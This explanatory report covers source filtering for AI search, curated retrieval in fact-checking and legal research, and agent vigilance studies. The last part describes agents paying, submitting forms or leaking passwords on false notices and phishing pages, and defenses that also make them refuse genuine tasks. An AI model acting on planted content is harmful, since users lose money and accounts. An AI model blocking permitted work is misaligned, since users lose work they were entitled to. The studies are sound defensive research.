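| Gemini with Google Search | Developers | Not described | Yes |

The limit of 100 entries in OpenAI's *Web search* documentation is ample for a specialized tool but restrictive for a general one. The Japanese allowlist is about 14 times as long, although each entry on an OpenAI list also covers a site's subdomains. OpenAI's sample code, written for a question about a diabetes drug, approves five sites, including the medical database PubMed, the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Developers can also request a list of every page the model consulted, which is usually longer than the list of citations and would help an auditor find a source that influenced an answer but was not cited.

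Ordinary users have a simpler control. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that they can limit a research task to sites they name, or have ChatGPT prioritize those sites while it searches the rest of the web. This infrastructural defense works only if users turn it on and know which sites to name. Few people click on links, so few will probably use it.

Claude's search tool can filter part of a site, such as one section of a newspaper, but the separate tool that opens pages compares only the domain, according to Anthropic's *Server tools* page. If a developer blocked one section in both tools, its pages would not appear in search results, but the model could still open one if it had the address. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* page, an administrator can also restrict the domains for a whole organization or switch search off. Google's documentation for Gemini describes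 how to exclude domains from Google Search results, but not how to approve only certain ones.

Filters can also let blocked sites through. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. This is one person's report about one small model, and the cause is unclear, but anyone who relies on a blocklist for health or legal answers should check the list of pages the AI consulted.

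An operator can also write the list of approved sources into the model's instructions, which is easier to set up but leaves the model free to cite other sites. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes an experiment that put 287 questions to Gemini 3 Pro with and without such a list and counted how often the model cited the listed sites. The paper cautions that a site missing from the list isn't necessarily untrustworthy.

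### Who chooses the sources

Even without source lists, someone already decides which sources AI answers draw on. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the search engines behind ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek return few results, often from a handful of favored sites that differ by platform. It also suggests that users are probably unaware of these preferences. The most common objection to source lists is political, since whoever writes the list decides what millions of people can learn from an AI answer. But people can at least argue about a published list, and both Niwa and colleagues and Loth and colleagues released theirs.

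That reply is a better argument for publishing lists than for any particular list. Reasonable people disagree about which sources to block. OpenAI's sample code blocks Wikipedia, while Niwa and colleagues trust Wikipedia's editors to vet other sites. Those editors enforce a sourcing policy, but Zhang and colleagues note that a single editor filled the Chinese edition with hundreds of fake articles on Russian history that went undiscovered for over a decade. Vykopal and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 65,000 AI answers in which left-leaning and centrist sources often had higher reliability ratings. A filter that uses such ratings would therefore shift the political mix of sources, even if every rating were fair.

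Small and foreign outlets are affected most by how a system treats unlisted sites. Suppose an Armenian newspaper investigates the rumor about the biological laboratory and finds it false. If an English-language rating service doesn't list the newspaper, a system that scores unlisted sites at 0 will discard the one good report on the subject. The rule would then worsen the data void it should protect against. *CRED-1* has the opposite weakness, because it covers mostly English-language sites and would treat a false story on an unlisted Armenian site as neutral. Niwa and colleagues propose repeating their procedure in each country with local registries and press associations. That seems right for Japan, but it would work badly in a country where the government controls the press association.

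Approved sites also make mistakes, as Cureus did with bixonimania, and an attacker may break into one. A short list makes such an error more dangerous because there are fewer other sources to contradict it. But an approved publisher usually has somebody who can correct the page, as Cureus eventually did, while an anonymous forum account may not. Source lists therefore work better with a two-source rule like the one that would have stopped the hot-dog page.

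Any list of sources handles breaking news poorly, because the first accounts of a flood or an explosion often come from witnesses on social media. A chatbot restricted to an allowlist would have no information about the event for the first minutes or hours. That may be acceptable if it tells users that no approved outlet has reported the event yet, since early posts also include many of the rumors. Approved pages also go out of date. Niwa and colleagues found that 46% of their questions had answers that can change over time, so a ministry page that was correct last year may be wrong today. Ratings also go out of date, since a site may change owners and keep its score.

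The decision to block forums is hardest on topics where they have the most useful information. People who want to cancel a cable subscription get better advice from customers who have done it than from the company. STORM and Co-STORM also retrieved the most recurring public pages, 48 and 20 respectively, on canceling Comcast's internet service. On weight-loss supplements, the three agents together found only one, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities' sites dominate that topic. This pattern favors filtering by topic. An operator could block forums for questions that official sources cover well, where little would be lost, and allow them for questions about cable companies, with a note that the advice comes from an anonymous post.

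Topic rules fail, however, where the subject is dangerous and official sources are thin. The 460 supplement questions mostly concerned substances that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose substances with little or no authoritative evidence that they work. Blocking forums for these questions would remove the invented compound, but it would also remove genuine reports of side effects and leave the agent with almost no sources. Even so, the most useful answer for someone deciding whether to inject an untested substance may be that there is no reliable evidence. An operator could also allow a few well-moderated forums instead of all of Reddit, as Claude's section-level search filter permits. The operator would have to keep monitoring those forums, because being on the approved list makes a forum a more attractive place to plant a post.

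## Curated retrieval in fact-checking, law firms and company assistants

Curated retrieval relies on a maintained collection, such as a fact-checker's archive, a legal publisher's database or a company's own manuals. Outsiders can't easily plant a page there, whereas pages on an approved site can change without the operator noticing. The answer will still be wrong if the collection lacks the right document or the model misreads it, and both happen more often than sellers of such systems used to suggest.

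### PolitiFact's archive

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured how much a curated collection helps models fact-check political claims. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization, rates claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", its label for ridiculous falsehoods. The researchers asked fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to predict PolitiFact's rating for 6,137 claims it had checked between 2007 and October 2024, with the option of answering "Not enough information".

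In the curated version of the test, the software searched 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave the model the closest matches. The table shows how often some of the models chose the same label as PolitiFact, with six summaries in the curated version.

| Model | Alone | With web search | With curated summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% | 84% |
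| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% | 83% |
| o1 | 42% | – | 87% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | – | 85% | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | – | 41% | – |

Web search helped OpenAI's models a lot but did not help Google's. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it probably found little useful information. When answering from memory, models that reason at length first, such as o1, did slightly better on average than the others.

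Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that curated summaries improved accuracy by 233% on average, as measured by macro F1, a score that gives all six labels equal weight. The gain is so large mainly because the models scored so badly without the summaries. For GPT-4o with web search, the gain was 21%. This smaller figure is more relevant because most people now use chatbots that can search.

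The curated test was also easier than it sounds, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was among the first six for 98% of the claims. A model mostly had to find the matching summary and copy its label. The smallest Llama model still got more than half the labels wrong. GPT-4o with both aids got about 8% wrong. Some 60% of those errors were on "Pants on Fire" claims, most of which it probably rated "False", a mistake that would hardly have misled someone asking about the claim.

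The models tested date from 2024 to March 2025, and current chatbots are much stronger, so the scores for models alone and with web search are probably out of date. DeVerna and colleagues argue that better models may not solve the problem, because the main limit is access to the right information. Testing these models can't settle that, but repeating the experiment with current ones would be cheap.

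How the models handled missing information may matter more to anyone building such a system. They had instructions to answer "Not enough information" if none of the summaries was relevant, which happened for about 3% of the claims, when the search missed the matching article. The models often gave a rating anyway, and sometimes abstained when they did have the right summary. The test understates the problem because the archive contained a fact-check of every claim in the test, whereas the public also asks about claims that PolitiFact has never examined. Suppose half of the public's questions were about unexamined claims and a chatbot abstained on a fifth of those. It would then give an unsupported verdict, with a fact-checker's name attached, on 40 of every 100 questions. New claims are the most likely to be missing from the archive, and the experiment did not test breaking news.

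### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have worked from curated collections for generations, and their professional rules require them to check what they cite, so their experience with AI is a good test of how much a duty to be vigilant protects people.

The best-known failure is *Mata v. Avianca*. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against an airline, and their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the court asked for the decisions, they handed in copies that ChatGPT had also written. On June 22, 2023, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mostly because they had stood by the fake decisions.

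Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has collected cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings since April 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the total large.

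Some of the decline may disappear as he adds older decisions. According to Vaquill (2026), a blog post by a company that sells legal data, the database contained 2,184 cases on October 10. It grew by 150 over the next six weeks, but only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. Adding another 86 cases to the third quarter would bring it level with the first, though the first may grow too.

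Studies disagree on whether newer models invent fewer citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 invented more than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Gubailovsky, on the Russian site TechInsider, describes a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references. GPT-5.1 is now several versions old, which may explain part of the difference.

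Even a complete count could not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. A case enters the database only if someone files false material, the judge or the other side notices, and the court writes about it. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he does not track all fake citations. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 documents with invented cases in one year and courts catch 20% of them, and the next year they file 500 and courts catch half. The count would rise from 200 to 250 even though the number of such filings halved. Courts are probably getting better at catching fakes, since software can now check whether a citation exists. The count could also fall while the problem grew, if AI tools invented fewer cases but made more errors that are harder to notice.

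The database also mixes people with very different duties. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 US entries in October concerned people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. That is a poor record for deterrence, given how famous *Mata* had become, but lawyers' use of AI also grew. Of the 587 entries, 116 record a professional sanction. Where the court ordered a payment, the median was $3,000 and the highest was $110,204.

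Courts treat these errors as failures to verify, whatever the tool did, and often impose harsher penalties when lawyers conceal them. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), a federal appeals court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and imposed a six-month suspension, but noted that the penalties might have been lighter had they admitted the errors and apologized early. The errors also extend beyond citations. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports a case in which ChatGPT invented police testimony.

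Courts have mostly responded by adding duties to check. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify in their filings that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. Lawyers already had to check this, so the rule mainly helps by reminding them when they file.

### Research tools built on case law

An AI research tool that searches only real court decisions should prevent invented cases. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States, and both launched such tools in late 2023. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the company avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

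Even these databases have included false material. The judge in *Mata* attached one of the invented cases to his ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both imported the case's full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within days and now show a notice above any decision that discusses fake citations. By June 2026 Lexis had 889 of these decisions and Westlaw 797. Both have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation.

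Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which remains the standard reference. They published the questions before the test to avoid accusations of picking ones the tools got wrong. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if the cited source didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without support.

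| Tool | What it searches | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | Cases, statutes, guides | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Cases, statutes, Westlaw's notes on them | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | Guides by Thomson Reuters's own attorney editors | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 45% |

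The last column, calculated from the others, shows the limits of a small, carefully edited collection. Practical Law had the most selective sources, written and maintained by more than 650 attorneys. It didn't give complete answers to most questions, which is appropriate when a system's sources don't cover the subject. But almost half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, about the same share as Westlaw's. The narrow collection left out a lot of true information without making the remaining answers more reliable.

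Westlaw's rate partly reflects its longer answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis. Each extra sentence could contain an error and takes a lawyer time to check. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates don't describe everyday use. Both companies have changed their products since.

Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to its Westlaw tool three times and, according to LawNext (2024), agreed only after they had published results for the other tools. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test and said it promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, not that the tool was perfect. That can be true in a narrow sense, since the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet this standard.

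Newer independent tests are scarce, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that they appear slowly while the tools change quickly. LawNext (2025) reports that three legal AI products and ChatGPT equaled or exceeded human lawyers in an October 2025 test by the benchmarking company Vals AI. However, Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the 200-question test did not include the market leaders. The study therefore did not measure the tools most US lawyers are likely to have.

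### How a real case can support a false statement

Court opinions are difficult sources for a language model because much of their text isn't law. A judge sets out what each side argued, what the lower court decided and which older rulings no longer apply, and then rules. Retrieval picks passages that resemble the question, which can come from any part of the opinion. If the model mistakes an argument for the ruling, it will cite a real case for something the court never held.

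Magesh and colleagues describe an answer from Westlaw's tool about a dispute over the online game *Second Life*. The tool wrote that the court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they made in the game, but the court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game. In another answer, the tool credited Alaska's highest court with a rule that the court had reversed.

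An AI tool may also cite a real case while describing law that has since been overturned. Lexis+ AI described a California ruling on car searches as valid law and cited the case that overturned it. It also said a Missouri law against camping on state land was in force, citing the case that struck it down. A lawyer who clicked the link and skimmed the opinion would find the law discussed at length and might take that as confirmation.

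Westlaw's tool sometimes stated an overruled rule without a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had marked as no longer good law. If so, a safeguard against citing bad cases removed the citation that would have exposed the error.

The causes differed by product. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, and poor retrieval to 47% of Lexis's. A better model would help more with reasoning errors, and a better search with poor retrieval. A curated collection is not enough to prevent either problem, since the right documents were already in the database.

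*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a test should therefore examine whether the authority cited for each claim supports it for the right place, date and type of court. Checking this takes far longer than checking that a case exists. In the earlier formula, d (the share of checks that find the error) is close to 100% for an invented case and much lower for a real case that the tool misdescribes.

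A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) had encountered this problem with both Westlaw's and Lexis's AI. When asked about temporary insanity in Missouri, a tool might give a plausible account of how the courts were divided and cite a case that did not support that account. The error came to light because the defender had read the case.

Not everyone reads the source, even after a warning. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who had to correct a brief that attributed invented quotations to real cases. His new version dropped the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. He led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had rules on AI use and had trained over 200 staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself, and the firm was not sanctioned.

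### Unemployment law in fifty states

Each US state has its own rules on unemployment insurance. Every year, attorneys at the Department of Labor spend more than six months reading the state codes and publish 200 pages of comparison tables. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) measures curated retrieval against the attorneys' work, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions based on those tables, such as whether a state lets people start a business while they draw benefits.

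They tested the fifty-state survey tools that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell, along with STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped build. STARA divides each state's code into provisions and attaches the definitions and cross-references that each one depends on. It narrows the set by keyword, then a language model judges which of the remaining provisions answer the question, and the answer cites them.

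| System | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best ordinary retrieval system in an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after the team reviewed its errors | 92% | 94% | 89% |

When Westlaw AI answered "yes", it was right half the time, no better than a guess. It tended to find a law on a related topic, such as deductions for child support, and treat it as the one in question. Lexis+ AI made the opposite error and missed 71% of the provisions that existed. When the researchers asked it about three states at a time instead of all fifty, half of its answers to a sample of 24 questions changed. The test was harder on Westlaw because its tool accepts only 300 characters per question, which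 forced the researchers to cut most of the explanation. Customers face the same limit, however.

The last row needs explaining. STARA answered "yes" 181 times where the official tables had "no". The team checked all of them and found that STARA was right in 135, where the attorneys had missed the provision. The attorneys' tables were therefore correct on at most 92% of the questions, the same share as STARA. For Michigan alone, the tables lacked nine provisions across 31 questions.

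This correction favors STARA somewhat. The team did not review the other tools' errors in the same detail, although Westlaw AI would have reached only 66% if it had answered "yes" to all 135. They also did not review the questions on which STARA and the attorneys agreed, so STARA's answer still counts as correct where both missed a provision. The study does not report any official relying on STARA to decide anyone's benefits.

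STARA's remaining errors are the kind that any organization's documents can cause. Many of the 44 reasoning errors involved expired rules that the states had never removed from their codes. For example, STARA presented a Michigan formula as current when it applies only to claims from before October 2000. In two cases it cited a law from the wrong state. It also missed 69 provisions that the official tables included, partly because its keyword filter had excluded provisions with unusual wording. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rule on part-time job searches was in regulations or agency policy, but STARA had searched only statutes.

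The vendors of the two commercial tools promise a survey in minutes, while STARA needs about 50 minutes per question. That is still far less than six months, and an agency could use the time saved to have attorneys check the citations.

### Controls for a company assistant

Companies, hospitals and public agencies run assistants on their own documents, for example to answer employees' questions about leave. Blanchard and colleagues found little data on how people use such assistants in real settings, so the best evidence on how to design them comes from neighboring fields. The table lists the usual controls and the failures each can catch.

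| Control | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| Every document has an owner and a review date | Expired rules, such as Michigan's formula from before 2000 |
| The search covers only documents the person may read | Confidential material in an answer, or another department's rules |
| The assistant declines when nothing relevant turns up | Answers from the model's memory or from an unrelated passage |
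| The answer links to the exact passage | Misread sources |
| The system logs questions, retrieved passages and answers | Gaps that nobody reports |
| Staff review a random sample of answers | Errors that users don't notice |

A review date is only useful if the software acts on it, by leaving out expired pages or showing the date in the answer. An owner matters most when two documents contradict each other, because the model can't identify the authoritative one unless somebody has marked it. The best solution is usually to delete the other one.

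The software should check access rights when it searches for documents. If it retrieves a confidential memo and only then instructs the model to keep it secret, a clever question may still get it out. Filtering the search by access rights can also make answers more accurate, because a nurse in one hospital won't see the dosage rules of another. However, two employees may get different answers to the same question without knowing why.

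Getting a system to decline at the right time is harder. A search tool returns the closest passages it has, even when none is relevant. DeVerna's models were instructed to abstain in that case but often didn't. The operator can set a minimum match score, below which the assistant shows a fixed message and the name of someone to ask. A high minimum makes the assistant refuse questions it could have answered, as Practical Law did, while a low one lets irrelevant passages through. The log helps the operator choose the score, since the refused questions show which documents are missing.

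Links to specific sources make human review more practical. Afane and colleagues could check all of STARA's apparent false positives because each answer pointed to a specific provision. They considered the same check impractical for Westlaw AI, which had 596 apparent false positives and mixed relevant with irrelevant sources. Reviewers also need a large enough sample to find rare errors. If 2% of an assistant's answers are wrong, a random sample of 50 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no wrong answers, and a 95% chance of finding at least one requires a sample of about 150. For medical or legal advice, a person can approve each answer before it goes out. Blanchard and colleagues list such review among the measures that improve the information itself, but it sacrifices most of the assistant's speed.

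All of this can make people less careful. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that an organization's brand on the tool makes it harder for people to judge how far to trust it, though researchers have hardly studied the effect. Court records contain some examples. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel for a brief that contained errors. The appeals court warned in April 2026 that such errors can still occur with products from "trusted legal technology providers". In October a federal court reviewed filings whose author had taken statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, according to *Commit or Abstain?*

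The approved tool's lower error rate may not make up for lawyers checking it less. *Commit or Abstain?* cites research in which general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal questions, compared with 33% for Westlaw in the 2024 test. The questions were different, so the comparison is only an illustration. If lawyers distrusted ChatGPT and caught half of its errors, 29% of its answers would mislead them, compared with 33% of Westlaw's if they trusted it completely. Westlaw would mislead them less often than ChatGPT once they caught about one in eight of its errors. That is a modest requirement, but Westlaw's errors are false descriptions of real cases, so lawyers would have to read the case to catch one.

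Testing an assistant alone doesn't show how well its users will do. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading AI models to work out what illness a patient had and where to seek care. The models did well when the researchers tested them alone, but the people who used them did worse than the models and no better than people who relied on their usual sources. An organization testing its assistant should also sample what employees or patients did after reading the answer.

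## Forewarning AI agents about false notices

In most of the cases so far, a person read an AI answer and then decided what to do. An AI agent that manages someone's email can read a false notice, fill in the form and send the payment before its user has seen anything. The agent itself then has to be vigilant, and researchers have tried to make it so with warnings, prebunks and training, the same measures that others use on people.

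### Rating a notice and acting on it

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine one from the same fictional organization. Of the false notices, 79 resembled familiar scams, asking for login details or payments. The other 117 concerned logistics, such as a changed schedule, location or procedure. In one training pair, the false notice announces that the fictional Brookfield University is closing for two weeks and that students must reapply for financial aid by 5 p.m. The genuine notice opens registration for a volunteer fair.

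Each trial was a single conversation. The model first rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7. A user then asked the model to act on the notice, for example by submitting a form with a student ID, and the model could use simulated tools for web forms, payments, messages and calendar entries. The researchers counted an action as harmful only if the model issued a complete command containing the harmful details. They also counted correct actions on genuine notices, so a model could not score well by refusing everything.

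The table shows how often each model carried out the harmful request.

| Model | No rating asked | Rating asked first | Rating asked first, notices rated 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% |

The last column shows that the models still acted on 27% to 99% of the notices they had just rated untrustworthy. Four of the five models acted more often on notices they rated more trustworthy. However, when the researchers added spelling mistakes, urgent wording and other signs of a scam, the average rating fell by almost a full point, but harmful actions fell by only 5 percentage points.

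Asking agents to rate a message's trustworthiness reduced harmful actions by 15 points on average, and by 27 points on requests for login details and payments. The question may barely affect legitimate work, since Llama and Gemma-2-9B completed 97.5% of a separate set of genuine requests with or without it. However, a test that asks this question first makes an agent look safer than it will be in use.

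The models may have acted on the notices only because a user explicitly asked for each action. To test this, Kanaan and colleagues ran a version in which the user forwarded the notice with the necessary details and left the decision to the model. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their earlier level. Gemini's rate fell from 28% to 1%, so obeying the user explains nearly all of its failures. Qwen, however, still acted on 65% of the notices. The models also completed fewer genuine tasks when the user didn't ask for them directly.

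Pradhan and Goley found a similar result that obedience can't explain, because nobody told their models to rely on the source with the impossible statistics. They had a language model check the reasoning text for signs of doubt. On the topic where the fault was easiest to see, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the figure in 29% of cases but still endorsed the source in 48% of those. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it in 24% and still endorsed the source in 77% of those. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports the same pattern for risky actions generally. Agents were almost perfect at answering questions about what was dangerous, worse at spotting the danger in a concrete situation, and worst at avoiding it.

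### The cost of a forewarning

The simplest defense in the experiment was a 44-word message that the model received before the task. It described notices about "urgent administrative deadlines, account verification, or fee payment" as a common form of fraud and told the model to verify them through an official channel before acting.

| Model | False notices acted on | Genuine requests completed | Gap in points |
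|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% | 21 → 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% | 16 → 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% | 1 → 3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% | 27 → 40 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% | 60 → 41 |

The forewarning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen, compared with an unrelated message. Gemma-2-27B improved the most because its compliance fell 20 points on false notices and only 7 on genuine ones. Gemini became much safer but stopped completing about half of the genuine tasks, so the gap between its compliance with genuine and false notices shrank from 60 points to 41.

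Even the Gemma-2-27B result depends on the measure. On d′, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, Gemma-2-27B falls from about 1.7 to 1.4 and Gemini from about 1.8 to 1.4, and Llama and Gemma-2-9B also fall. Because d′ is sensitive to small changes near 100%, Gemma-2-27B's drop from 99% to 92% on genuine requests lowers it more than the drop from 72% to 52% on false ones raises it. The models mostly became less willing to act, and by this measure none of the four became better at telling false notices from genuine ones.

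An operator will care more about the number of tasks affected. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and 10 rest on false notices. At the rates in the table, the forewarning would stop Gemini from carrying out about two harmful requests but leave about 400 genuine ones undone. For Gemma-2-27B, it would also stop two and leave about 70 undone. That could still be worthwhile if each harmful action emptied a bank account and each undone task took the user a minute. But even without the forewarning, Gemini refused all 79 notices asking for login details or payments. The forewarning prevented only harm from false logistics, which is usually less serious.

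None of the experiment's four tools could look anything up, so a model that followed the forewarning literally could not verify a notice and could only stop. An agent with web access might complete more genuine tasks. On the other hand, the experiment may understate refusals of genuine notices if many of them resembled the one about the volunteer fair, which lacked the deadlines and fees that the forewarning mentions. Real universities send urgent notices about financial aid, and a forewarned agent would probably refuse more of those.

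### Prebunks and training

Kanaan and colleagues also tried two prebunks, each about 200 words long. One used examples written like news reports, and the other used examples that told the reader to do something, as the false notices did. Neither worked better than the forewarning on any model. Both made the models' credibility ratings more accurate, even for Qwen, which still acted on 99% of the false notices.

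An earlier, smaller study by the same team, using 20 notices, found more benefit from examples. A short forewarning with one worked example cut Gemma-2-27B's harmful actions from 77% to 23%, compared with 44% for the forewarning alone, and the model still completed 90% of genuine requests. On Llama, the forewarning worked better without the example. Researchers dispute whether prebunking teaches people to tell true information from false or makes them more distrustful in general, and the answer for AI seems to vary by model.

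Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model through further training, had a larger effect. The researchers trained Llama and Gemma-2-9B to refuse 249 false notices and to carry out the action requested in 249 genuine ones. They tested the models on 204 real attacks, which were scam text messages and false claims from fact-checkers' archives. They trained a comparison version only on genuine notices.

| Model and test | Attacks acted on, untrained | Trained on genuine notices only | Trained to refuse false notices | Genuine requests completed after refusal training |
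|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rating asked first | 78% | 97% | 27% | 97% |
| Llama, no rating | 92% | 98% | 71% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating asked first | 87% | 99% | 16% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 94% | 99% | 44% | 99% |

Refusal training worked far better when the researchers also asked for a rating, although the training examples didn't include that question. Without the rating, Llama's improvement varied so much between three training runs that it could be due to chance. The training and the test used the same four tools, so the protection may not carry over to agents with different tools. Adding a prebunk to the trained models reduced harmful actions further, to 13% and 7%, but it also lowered the share of genuine requests they completed to 76% and 72%.

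The middle column suggests a risk for companies that train agents on their own records. A model trained only on genuine requests became more likely to carry out harmful ones, and company records of completed tasks consist mostly of genuine requests.

### Current models

Four of the five models in this experiment are open models from 2024 and 2025 with 8 to 27 billion parameters, much smaller than leading commercial systems. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest, was also the safest. Tests of other recent models suggest that they resist obvious fraud well but often refuse genuine requests too.

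*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) gave nine models a mixture of harmless emails and phishing emails designed to be persuasive. The published rates imply that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 complied with none of 82 malicious requests, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with two. Qwen-Max complied with most of them. But GPT-5.6 reported 20 of the 58 harmless emails and Grok 4.6 reported 24, compared with 10 for Claude and six for Gemini. The benchmark's detection rate is less informative because it counts archiving or ignoring an email as detecting phishing. By that standard, GPT-5.6 also detected phishing in 49 of the harmless emails.

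Agents complied more often when they had a task to finish. In Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues' *CredLeakBench* (2026), agents could open web pages and submit passwords. All seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, sometimes sent account data to fake sites, even when the user had only asked them to sort an inbox. They leaked less when sorting an inbox than when asked to log in, but every model also left more genuine requests undone.

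False news is harder to catch than phishing because it has no suspicious web address or request for a password. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on forecasting share prices and other events from retrieved news. Adding one invented article to the sources reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. When asked to identify fabricated articles, the models flagged the invented ones but also nearly half of the genuine news. One forecasting system's supervising component noticed weak sourcing but had no rule for acting on it. The strongest combination of defenses stopped small attacks but also discarded 39% of the genuine news.

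### Giving an agent something to check

Agents did better when they had a reliable fact to compare with the message. Ahmed and colleagues found that most of their defenses reduced leaks but also hurt performance on genuine tasks. The exception was giving the agent the services' official web addresses and telling it to check them, which reduced both leaks and refusals for most models when a user had asked the agent to log in.

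Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, compared a specific rule with general advice. Seven models played customer-service agents that could change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of them, including the two newest, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, never broke the rule in 960 conversations each without valid confirmation, and they carried out at least 98% of the confirmed requests. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which in a separate quiz gave up correct answers at least 96% of the time when a user insisted on a wrong one. The researchers then gave it the general instruction to change an answer only for reasons that held up when it re-examined them. When users claimed expertise, it accepted wrong answers 11% of the time instead of 97%, but it accepted valid corrections only 38% of the time instead of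 99%.

Longer guidance can also work if it includes instructions on where to look. *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026) describes a test of eight models in 30 workplace scenarios. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, typed a user's password into a fake login page and only afterwards pointed out that the address was a lookalike. Critical failures across all models fell from 287 to 10 when the models received a 1,200-word security guide, which includes instructions for reading a web address before opening it. This gain is much larger than the gain from forewarning, probably because a fake address is visible evidence of fraud, while a false notice about a changed deadline may contain no such clue. However, 1Password, which sells a password manager, wrote both the guide and the test, and Meller doesn't report how many genuine tasks the guided models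 refused.

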